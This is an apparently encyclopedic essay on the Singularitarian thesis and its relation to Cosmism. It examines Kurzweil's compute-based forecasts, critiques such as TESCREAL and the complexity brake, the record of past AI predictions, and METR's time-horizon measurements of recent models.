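# The Singularitarian thesis: will AI-driven change begin this century and then outrun human experience?

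## Cosmism, Singularitarianism and the claim that separates them

Cosmism is the view that intelligence can and should grow beyond the human and spread through the universe. It began with a group of Russian thinkers in the nineteenth century, and the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived the name in 2010. Cosmists set no date for this. The Singularitarian thesis is a forecast about much the same future, in which artificial intelligence begins to transform the world this century, AI systems at some point start to drive their own improvement, and events then move faster than people can follow. Writers call this hypothetical event the Singularity, and the movement that grew around it Singularitarianism.

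Cosmism and Singularitarianism have shared members, organisations and a good deal of vocabulary, and critics often treat them as one thing. But they differ in how easily evidence could refute them. Singularitarians predict that AI will remake the world within a few decades, which could turn out to be wrong. Cosmists think that minds could and should fill the universe, and nothing that happens by 2100 is likely to refute either claim.

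### The Cosmists

The Russian Cosmist Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to abolish death and bring every past generation back to life by scientific means, and he looked to other planets for room to house them. The most famous Russian Cosmist is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of rocket flight. According to a Wikipedia summary that Goertzel (2010) borrows in *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Tsiolkovsky believed that settling space would perfect the human race and bring immortality and a carefree existence, and that even atoms have a kind of mind.

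Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher and a friend of Goertzel's, used "Cosmism" more narrowly. His Cosmists want to build strong artificial intelligence that will eventually leave the Earth and colonise the universe, and they consider humanity's fate minor by comparison. Goertzel describes both Tsiolkovsky's sense and de Garis's as generally harmonious with his own, but he says little about how they differ. Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky wanted to save and perfect human beings, while a Cosmist of de Garis's kind could accept a future in which humanity plays no part without much regret.

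Goertzel's own Cosmism is a "practical philosophy", by which he means a world-view that also offers guidance for living. Its values are joy, growth and freedom (or choice) for all beings, and it leaves every belief open to revision. Much of the book has little to do with machines: there are chapters on meditation, work and play, and compassion, and Goertzel defends panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness. For the future he opens with "Ten Cosmist Convictions", which he adapted from a list that the futurist Giulio Prisco had posted to the mailing list of a group called the Order of Cosmic Engineers. In brief:

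1. Humans will merge with technology, and some will grow into intelligences far beyond the human.
2. People will develop sentient AI and mind uploading, the transfer of a mind from the brain to a computer or some other medium.
3. They will spread to the stars and merge with other species there.
4. They will build virtual worlds that sentient beings can inhabit.
5. They will learn to engineer spacetime.
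6. Science will deliver most of what religions promise, and eventually resurrect the dead.
7. Intelligent life will become the main factor in the evolution of the cosmos.
8. Technology will drastically reduce material scarcity.
9. New ethical systems will emerge, with the spread of joy, growth and freedom among their principles.
10. Life will become fundamentally better, as an experience, for humans and their successors.

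The list contains no year and no level of machine intelligence at which anything special happens. It has very little about pace. The merger with technology proceeds "to a rapidly increasing extent", in a phase "just picking up speed about now", and the resurrection of the dead comes "eventually". The phrase about picking up speed describes the present without setting a deadline, and an enthusiast could have agreed with it in 1960. Prisco also explained that by "will" he meant intention and confidence, not inevitability, so the convictions are closer to a pledge than to a prediction.

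Prisco and Goertzel's ten Cosmist convictions hardly commit anyone to a timetable, as the range of people who can accept them shows. In *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism*, Cannon (2010), a Mormon transhumanist, considered all ten and agreed with most. He had reservations about uploading and expected new scarcities to replace old ones, but he endorsed the resurrection of the dead especially warmly. He also added a condition that Prisco and Goertzel had left out, that no global catastrophe gets in the way.

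Goertzel had been Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for AI, the organisation at the centre of the Singularitarian movement, and he says he supports the movement's ideas. But he declined to write a Singularitarian manifesto. The Singularity is one particular hypothetical event, and he says most of his points hold whether or not it happens, for instance if technology changes mind and reality just as deeply "but more gradually". He also thought a philosophy focused on a single event, with its precursors and aftermath, was too narrow to be a coherent world-view.

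Goertzel's forecasts were much closer to those of the Singularitarians. In the same book, he conceded that the AI programs of 2010 were very far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. But he thought superhuman AGI might arrive within a few decades, and would do so "almost certainly during this century". He also thought that an AI more intelligent than people would probably go on to improve its own mind in ways people could not comprehend. He did not make these forecasts part of Cosmism, so a reader can accept his Cosmism without them.

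### What "Singularitarian" has meant

Mark Plus, a writer in an early transhumanist movement called the Extropians, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted the word for a movement he planned to build. By his own account, which the Alignment Forum reproduces in its entry on the term, he asked Plus for ownership of the word, got it, and defined the term "to involve activism".

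*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) sets out four principles that define a Singularitarian. One of them, activism, changed the meaning of the word "Singularitarian". It requires a person to believe that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and to work toward it. Thinking it possible or probable is not enough. Yudkowsky grades this commitment at 25% for helping when an opportunity comes up, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for full-scale planning to create them.

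Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people trigger with machines. Yudkowsky doesn't object to a believer who expects it to set off Armageddon, as long as the believer keeps the two terms separate. Globalism requires that the Singularity happen to the whole human race. In his terms, someone who hopes to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind may be a posthumanist but is not a Singularitarian. The remaining principle, which concerns the Singularity itself, allows a wide range of outcomes. A weak Singularity might end poverty and hunger through enormously faster economic progress, while a stronger one might turn the mass of the planet into computers. Yudkowsky thought the choice between these should make little difference to what a Singularitarian does.

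None of the four principles contains a date, so the founding text of organised Singularitarianism is no more specific than the convictions about when the Singularity will happen. Its author expected it fairly soon but did not make that expectation a condition of membership.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea, loosened the term again in 2005. He defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, which requires no action. Later, Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* used the term for a set of views about the possible arrival of AGI, and some people apply it to anyone who predicts a Singularity. The Singularitarian thesis is only the predictive part of these views, so someone who dreads the Singularity can hold it as firmly as someone who works for it.

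### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil (2005) combines the Cosmist picture with the forecast in *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the history of the universe as the evolution of patterns of information. Each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the one before it to produce the next, a process Kurzweil calls indirection.

| Epoch | Where the information lies | What it gives rise to |
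|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, human intelligence included |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | A technology base that has absorbed the methods of biology | Vastly expanded intelligence that spreads into space |
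| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | (the end of the sequence) |

Kurzweil's sixth epoch is essentially Cosmism. Intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute as well as physics allows, which is close to what Prisco and Goertzel describe when they write of intelligent life steering the cosmos. Kurzweil differs from them in giving a timetable. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, and he expects the growth of technology to look almost vertical before the middle of this century.

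Kurzweil gets that date from a separate argument about exponential trends, his "law of accelerating returns". Indirection explains why one stage leads to another, but not how long any stage should last. His dates stop at the fifth epoch. He makes the pace of the sixth depend on whether anything can travel faster than light. If the trends turned out to be wrong by a hundred years, the last row of the table would not need to change.

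### Three senses of "singularity"

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Kurzweil credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first applying the term to human history. In the 1950s, von Neumann remarked that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as people had known them. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted later writers on the singularity into three schools, and the Alignment Forum lists a representative of each.

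Kurzweil represents the idea of accelerating change, in which technology helps produce better technology, so progress speeds up along smooth and usually exponential curves. On this view, people who expect linear progress underestimate what is coming. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge represents the idea of a barrier to prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. In his account, once smarter-than-human minds shape events, people can foresee the results about as well as a dog can foresee human affairs. The statistician I. J. Good represents the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines that are better than people at designing machines produce still better ones, and years of AI progress happen in months or less.

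These senses are in some tension. If technological change follows smooth curves, forecasters can use them to predict the future to some extent, which a barrier to prediction would rule out. Accelerating change also doesn't require a machine that improves itself, since people with ever better tools could produce it. Most authors still mix the senses. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) begins with the acceleration of technological progress and a few lines later attributes the coming break to the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

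A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether quickly or slowly.

Definitions of AGI differ. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines it as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans. Goertzel's test is whether a system can transfer knowledge from one domain to another, create new ideas, and orient itself in a new situation as well as a person can. A machine might meet one definition years before the other, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the forecaster's definition.

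### Whether the two belong to one ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think these movements should be studied together. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (a movement to do the most good that evidence allows) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in ethics), and they followed it with a paper in 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. On this view, that tradition's racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread among AGI developers. Their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise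 power, while talk of "safety" and of benefit to humanity shields the developers from accountability.

Part of the case for linking these movements is historical. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, the transcript of a public conversation between Torres and Gebru, Torres says that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. The early ones hoped to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to modify people directly, and transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human. The rest of the case is that the movements share members. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is in or close to almost every movement on the list. Gebru found Goertzel's manifesto through an early book on AGI that Goertzel had worked on, so the link between AGI and Cosmism looked direct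 to her. Torres describes Singularitarianism as a version of transhumanism that especially emphasizes the intelligence explosion, and Cosmism as "transhumanism on steroids". Torres considers even the quarrel between AI "doomers" and "accelerationists" an internal one, since both sides imagine the same digital, space-faring utopia and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone before it is reached.

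In the fullest reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held the rest. The term "TESCREAList" covers both Yudkowsky, who now wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks nobody knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people who delay AI have blood on their hands. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

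Brennan concedes to the critics that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue with each other only because they share premises that most people do not: that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan accepts that outsiders need a name for this common ground, much as a medieval peasant would need the idea of liberal democracy to understand a quarrel between Republicans and Democrats. The interviewer R. U. Sirius, an old associate of the transhumanists, had a similar doubt to Brennan's and pressed Torres on whether many people really accept the whole set of views. Globaia, whose guide follows the 2024 paper, notes that not all adherents hold all the views and that the paper's claim concerns the ideologies behind the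 race to AGI. That caveat somewhat weakens Brennan's objection to the paper, but it does less to answer the objection to Torres's more sweeping journalism.

Gebru and Torres have the stronger case on shared history and personnel. Goertzel's record supports it, since he held posts in both the transhumanist and the Singularitarian organisations and dismissed the differences between such labels as a matter for sociologists with time on their hands. Brennan seems right about doctrine. Goertzel ends his discussion of the risks of superhuman AGI with "bring it on", and a category that includes both him and Yudkowsky is a poor guide to what its members want done. The eugenics charge concerns the forecasters' motives. If it is correct, it is a reason to check their numbers with some suspicion, since people tend to predict what they long for, but it would not show that the numbers are wrong.

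### Four claims inside the forecast

The Singularitarian thesis makes claims about timing, a threshold, the speed of change after that threshold and the spread of change to the wider world. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and Cosmism depends on some of them more than others.

The timing claim is that AI-driven change begins this century. If AGI did not arrive until 2300, that claim would fail, but the Cosmist convictions would survive, apart from the aside about a phase picking up speed now. People alive today would no longer expect to take part in the change, which would matter to many Cosmists; Goertzel expected uploading within a few decades, or "at worst during this century". His case for adopting the philosophy would also weaken, because he argues that older world-views will be terrible guides through a transition he believes is close. He does maintain that Cosmism would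 be interesting and relevant without any Singularity.

The threshold claim is that AI systems at some level of ability begin to drive their own improvement, so that progress no longer depends mainly on human researchers. Without a threshold, people could still build very capable machines, but they would have to build each new one themselves, probably with more researchers, chips and money every time. That is compatible with Cosmism, because none of the ten convictions depends on who builds the machines. A ceiling on intelligence would be a far more serious problem for Cosmism. If AI fails to improve itself because no mind can go much beyond the best human ones, the conviction about intelligences far beyond the human domain is false, and a large part of the Cosmist programme fails with it. For a while the two cases could look alike, because AI would progress in both without runaway self-improvement.

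Even after AI crosses a threshold, change could be slow. Each AI system might help build its successor but still need years to do so, because experiments and hardware manufacturing take time. The thesis would then lose its most distinctive element, the claim that people cannot keep up. A slow take-off might relieve some Cosmists. Goertzel thinks that a mind that changes smoothly, and feels itself persist as it changes, remains the same mind, but that a mind that changes too fast in effect dies and another takes its place. He imagines one group of minds that gives up continuity and races ahead, and another that keeps it and transcends more slowly. A slow take-off would give more people the chance to join the slower group.

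Spread is the claim that faster progress in AI leads to faster change in everything else, including factories, medicine, government and ordinary life. But AI research could accelerate enormously while construction, clinical trials and legislation continue at their old pace. Singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense need this claim to be true, because under his principle of Globalism an event that affected only its makers would not be the Singularity they work for. For Cosmists, a delay in spread would only postpone their goals. A permanent failure to spread would hurt them more than the failure of any other claim and leave them with little more than virtual worlds, because settling the stars, engineering spacetime and ending scarcity all require intelligence to control matter.

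The four claims are not wholly independent. The claim about speed after a threshold is false if there is no threshold. The claims about timing and spread, which are all the accelerating-change school needs, can be true without the other two. Human researchers could make every improvement to AI themselves, and the resulting machines could still transform the economy well before 2100.

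## Dating the change from trends in computing power

For decades, forecasters usually estimated when AI-driven change would begin by comparing computers with brains. They estimated how many calculations a human brain performs each second, extrapolated how many a fixed sum of money would buy in future years, and found the year in which the two figures met. This method estimates when computing power equal to a brain's will become cheap, but a separate argument is needed to establish whether intelligence will arrive at the same time.

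### The calculation with Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book on the Singularity, uses 10¹⁶ for a machine that does the same job as each region of the brain without copying every cell.

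For the price of computing he fitted a curve to data from twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, the curve is:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For $1,000, Kurzweil's formula gives 10⁻⁵ calculations per second in 1900, or about one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. It reaches 10¹⁶ per second, his figure for the human brain, in 2023, so he dates a brain's worth of computing for $1,000 to that year.

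The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Kurzweil himself estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which the same curve reaches in 2031 or 2032. If the true figure were 10¹³, the curve would have reached it in 2013. A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by only about nine years in either direction, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings and computing power on this curve doubles about once a year.

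This makes the method look more robust than it is, because the date depends heavily on the growth rate, even though it hardly depends on neuroscience. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same thousandfold error would delay the predicted date by twenty years, and later predictions would be delayed too.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec instead estimated the brain's power by comparing the retina with computer programs that do similar visual work, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put it at about 10¹³ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. He later raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and moved his forecast for cheap brain-scale machines to the 2020s, though he did not expect robots to rival human intelligence until the 2040s.

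Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of hardware. He also described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of it, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, those two estimates are only about thirty years apart.

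Vinge expected software development to involve many false starts, so he thought machine minds would probably come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He also wrote that if the Singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His test for human-level AI is a strict version of the Turing test, in which human judges question a machine and a person by text and try to tell them apart. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass by 2029.

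### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains his curve with his law of accelerating returns, under which progress speeds up because technology helps produce better technology. He applies the law to biological evolution as well. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the rate of 2000.

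The appendix derives the law for computing in two stages. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) and that knowledge grows in proportion to power (dW/dt = c₂V). Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

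Kurzweil then assumes that spending on computation also grows exponentially (N = c₃e^(c₄t)). If knowledge (W) grows in proportion to spending times computing power, then dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The growth rate itself now grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. The curve becomes extremely steep but stays finite at every date. He considered equations that reach infinity at a fixed time but rejected them because matter and energy appear to be finite.

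The derivation depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. If discoveries become harder to make, growth slows. Kurzweil thinks his assumption is conservative, since separate improvements to a computer tend to multiply each other's effects. In practice, the case for double exponential growth rests on the data. In 2001 he plotted the computing power per dollar of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale and found that the line curved upward. The doubling time had fallen from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

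### Why the Singularity comes sixteen years after human-level AI

Kurzweil's 2045 date is a claim about the total amount of computation in machines and does not depend directly on the first human-level system. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the book's argument. Kurzweil projects that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He expects the world to be spending around a trillion dollars a year on computing by then, which would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, his estimate for all living human brains combined (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each).

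Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity because he thinks the change is not yet profound enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a trillion dollars to add, in a single year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billion. It is hard to see why machines equal to all of humanity would leave the world largely unchanged, so the threshold might serve only as an upper bound on when something disruptive must have happened. Kurzweil's argument contains no good answer to this. A human-level machine in 2029 would confirm his first date but leave the second open, and the second would become irrelevant if AI transformed the world in 2035.

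The event predicted for 2045 has also changed. In 2005, the prediction was that the machine intelligence produced in 2045 would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. The 2024 book predicts instead that people will have merged with AI and extended their own minds "many millions-fold". This is a smaller increase, and it depends on connecting brains to computers, a step whose timing cannot be inferred from the hardware trend.

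### Hardware without software

A computer with the power of a brain may still lack the software to use it, as Kurzweil has always accepted. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said that many observers accepted his claims about hardware and that the real controversy was over the software. His plan for the software was to reverse-engineer the brain. Scanning tools were improving exponentially, and he expected working models of each brain region soon after the data became available.

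In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that human-level software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that this understanding does not grow exponentially. The more deeply researchers study a natural system, the more special cases and new theory they need to describe it, a problem Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

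Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated how much there is to understand. The human genome, with its repetition removed, holds about 50 million bytes of information, and only part of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must have a fairly compact design that repeats many times, as the cerebellum does. His reply is weaker than it looks. The biologist PZ Myers had already criticized the same argument, objecting that a genome produces a brain only through a long process of development, whose chemistry researchers would also have to understand.

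AI researchers built the language models of the 2020s by training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, without a detailed model of the brain or much theory of cognition. Allen and Greaves may well have been right that neuroscience is slow, but they were wrong to treat understanding the brain as a precondition for capable software. Kurzweil was also wrong about how it would be developed, though his timing was closer than theirs.

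Kurzweil answers the software objection better in his 2024 book than in his reply to Allen. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told Kurzweil in 1964 that stacking many layers would overcome its limits. Researchers could not show how well that worked until computing became cheap enough, and between 1969 and 2016 its price-performance improved about 2.8 billion-fold. On this account, cheap hardware helps researchers discover good software. The history partly supports Kurzweil, but better training methods and network designs also mattered, and trends in computing prices could not have predicted when those would arrive.

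### S-curves and the choice of milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that technological change follows an S-curve, like the number of rabbits on a new continent, which grows exponentially until food runs short and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, so early data can fit both equally well and give forecasters very little indication of where the ceiling is. Modis fitted an S-curve to major milestones in history and concluded that the rate of change was already near its peak around 2000.

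Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but claims that a new one takes over each time the old one levels off. Computing had already passed from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow. Nanotubes did not take over, and progress continued mainly because engineers built silicon chips that perform huge numbers of simple operations in parallel. This supports Kurzweil's general claim, although past replacements do not guarantee another.

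Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil wrote that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, then the same again in seven. If each later step also took half as long as the last, the steps would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. The fault lies more in the illustration than in the theory, because if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the next two steps take about four and a half and three and a half years, and progress never becomes infinite.

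The charts of historical milestones are more open to criticism. Kurzweil plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, against how long ago they happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line, which he reads as steady acceleration. But people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Anyone who lists about the same number of events for the last hundred years, the last thousand and the last ten thousand will get a similar line. A scholar who did this in 1500 would have concluded that history was accelerating towards 1500.

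Kurzweil answers that he used lists from fifteen different sources and found the same pattern in each. This rules out that he invented the pattern by choosing the events himself, but the sources could all share the same bias. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* also raises the suspicion that he picked examples to fit his law. Counterexamples are not hard to find. The reviewer in Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) had to wait as long for the book to arrive from the United States as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, unless he paid for air freight. These objections don't apply to the price of computing, which people can measure without deciding what counts as a milestone.

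### How the forecasts have fared

Computing has become far cheaper, though more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. His 2024 book reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, doubling about every sixteen months. His 2005 formula implied a roughly 220,000-fold gain over the same period. If the formula was right about the starting level, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023, and at the same pace it will buy 10¹⁶ in about 2028.

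The acceleration has not continued either. The doubling time fell from three years to one but has since risen to sixteen months, and the 2024 book describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. This matters little for when a brain's worth of computing becomes cheap, but it matters a great deal for the 2045 date. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about fifteen years requires a doubling every six months. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ until the early 2070s. Spending ten times as much would bring Kurzweil's threshold forward by only four or five years.

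Kurzweil's predictions about particular technologies have been less accurate than his predictions about computing. Most of the predictions below come from the questions and answers to *The Singularity Is Near*; the one about reading is from the 2001 essay.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
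| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2020 (2023 in the appendix) | Late; about 2028 on the trend to 2023 |
| Computers read text and model what it means | 2010s | Broadly achieved by language models, a few years late |
| Medicine can overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing | 2010s | Wrong |
| Effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | Wrong |
| Table-top machines build almost any product from cheap raw materials | 2020s | No sign of them, with three years left |

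The forecasts that failed concern medicine, brain science and manufacturing, where faster computers do not remove the need for trials, experiments and new materials. Kurzweil expected these fields to become information technologies and then improve as fast as computing, but so far they have not.

According to a critical account, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil graded his own predictions at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade the forecasts in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated a little under half of the forecasts for 2009 as true or weakly true, but only about a quarter of those for 2019, and they rated more than half of the 2019 forecasts as plainly false. The ten-year result is respectable for predictions this specific, but the drop over twenty years is a reason for caution about 2045, a date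 he set forty years ahead.

The 2029 forecast is still open and has come to look less eccentric. Kurzweil notes that a 2018 survey of AI experts pointed to about 2060 for human-level machine intelligence, but that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029 by May 2022. Vinge's window has four years left. In his abstract he went further, predicting that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, and nothing had clearly met it.

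### Does the date always recede?

Critics often say that human-level AI is always predicted to be twenty years away. Vinge himself repeated the journalist Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such predictions for thirty years. I. J. Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the complaint in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of the 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. A date that far ahead is close enough to be exciting but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it soon. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save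 their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts. AI Impacts later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. They had misread a column recording how each forecaster reached a prediction as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. The correction removes their evidence that expertise makes no difference, but does not affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years. AI Impacts also found in the same data that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Part of the optimism may therefore come from who chooses to work on AGI and to publish a date for it.

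The cluster is good evidence against trusting a forecast just because an informed person made it. It is weaker evidence against the forecasts based on computing power, which have a stated method and fixed dates. Vinge named years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline. Kurzweil published his date of 2029 in 1999, and it is now three years away.

The charge that the Singularity always recedes implies that its predicted dates slip by a year for every year that passes. Kurzweil's date for a brain's worth of computing at $1,000 slipped by about five years between 2005 and 2023, so the charge does not fit that prediction. It fits his 2045 date for the Singularity much better. He originally defined the Singularity by an amount of computation, a billion times the computing power of all human brains. On the trend since 2005, the date for reaching that amount has slipped by more than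 twenty-five years in eighteen, to the early 2070s, though he still gives 2045. The early 2070s are still within this century, however, and the timing claim does not require that much computing power.

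## Dating the change from what AI systems can do and from expert forecasts

Cheap computing power is at best a precondition for AI-driven change, so forecasters prefer to extrapolate from what AI systems can do. For a long time they had no suitable unit for this. Exam scores stop at 100%, and ten points on one exam may represent far more progress than on another. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no upper limit, the length of task that a system can complete. Many recent forecasts of AGI start from this measure.

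### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they range from about a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

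METR fits a separate curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the probability of success and t is the length of the task. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results, and β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter, often much shorter. Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, first scored about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

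A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the time an AI can work by itself, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means even odds on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

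### How fast the horizon doubles

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
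| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows are the values METR (2026) published in January with a new set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow and so exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut recent values by up to 20%, as METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it changes the trend very little.

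The choice of period matters much more. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the new tasks, but before the March correction, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) had estimated 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. A common central estimate is now four months, or roughly 120 days.

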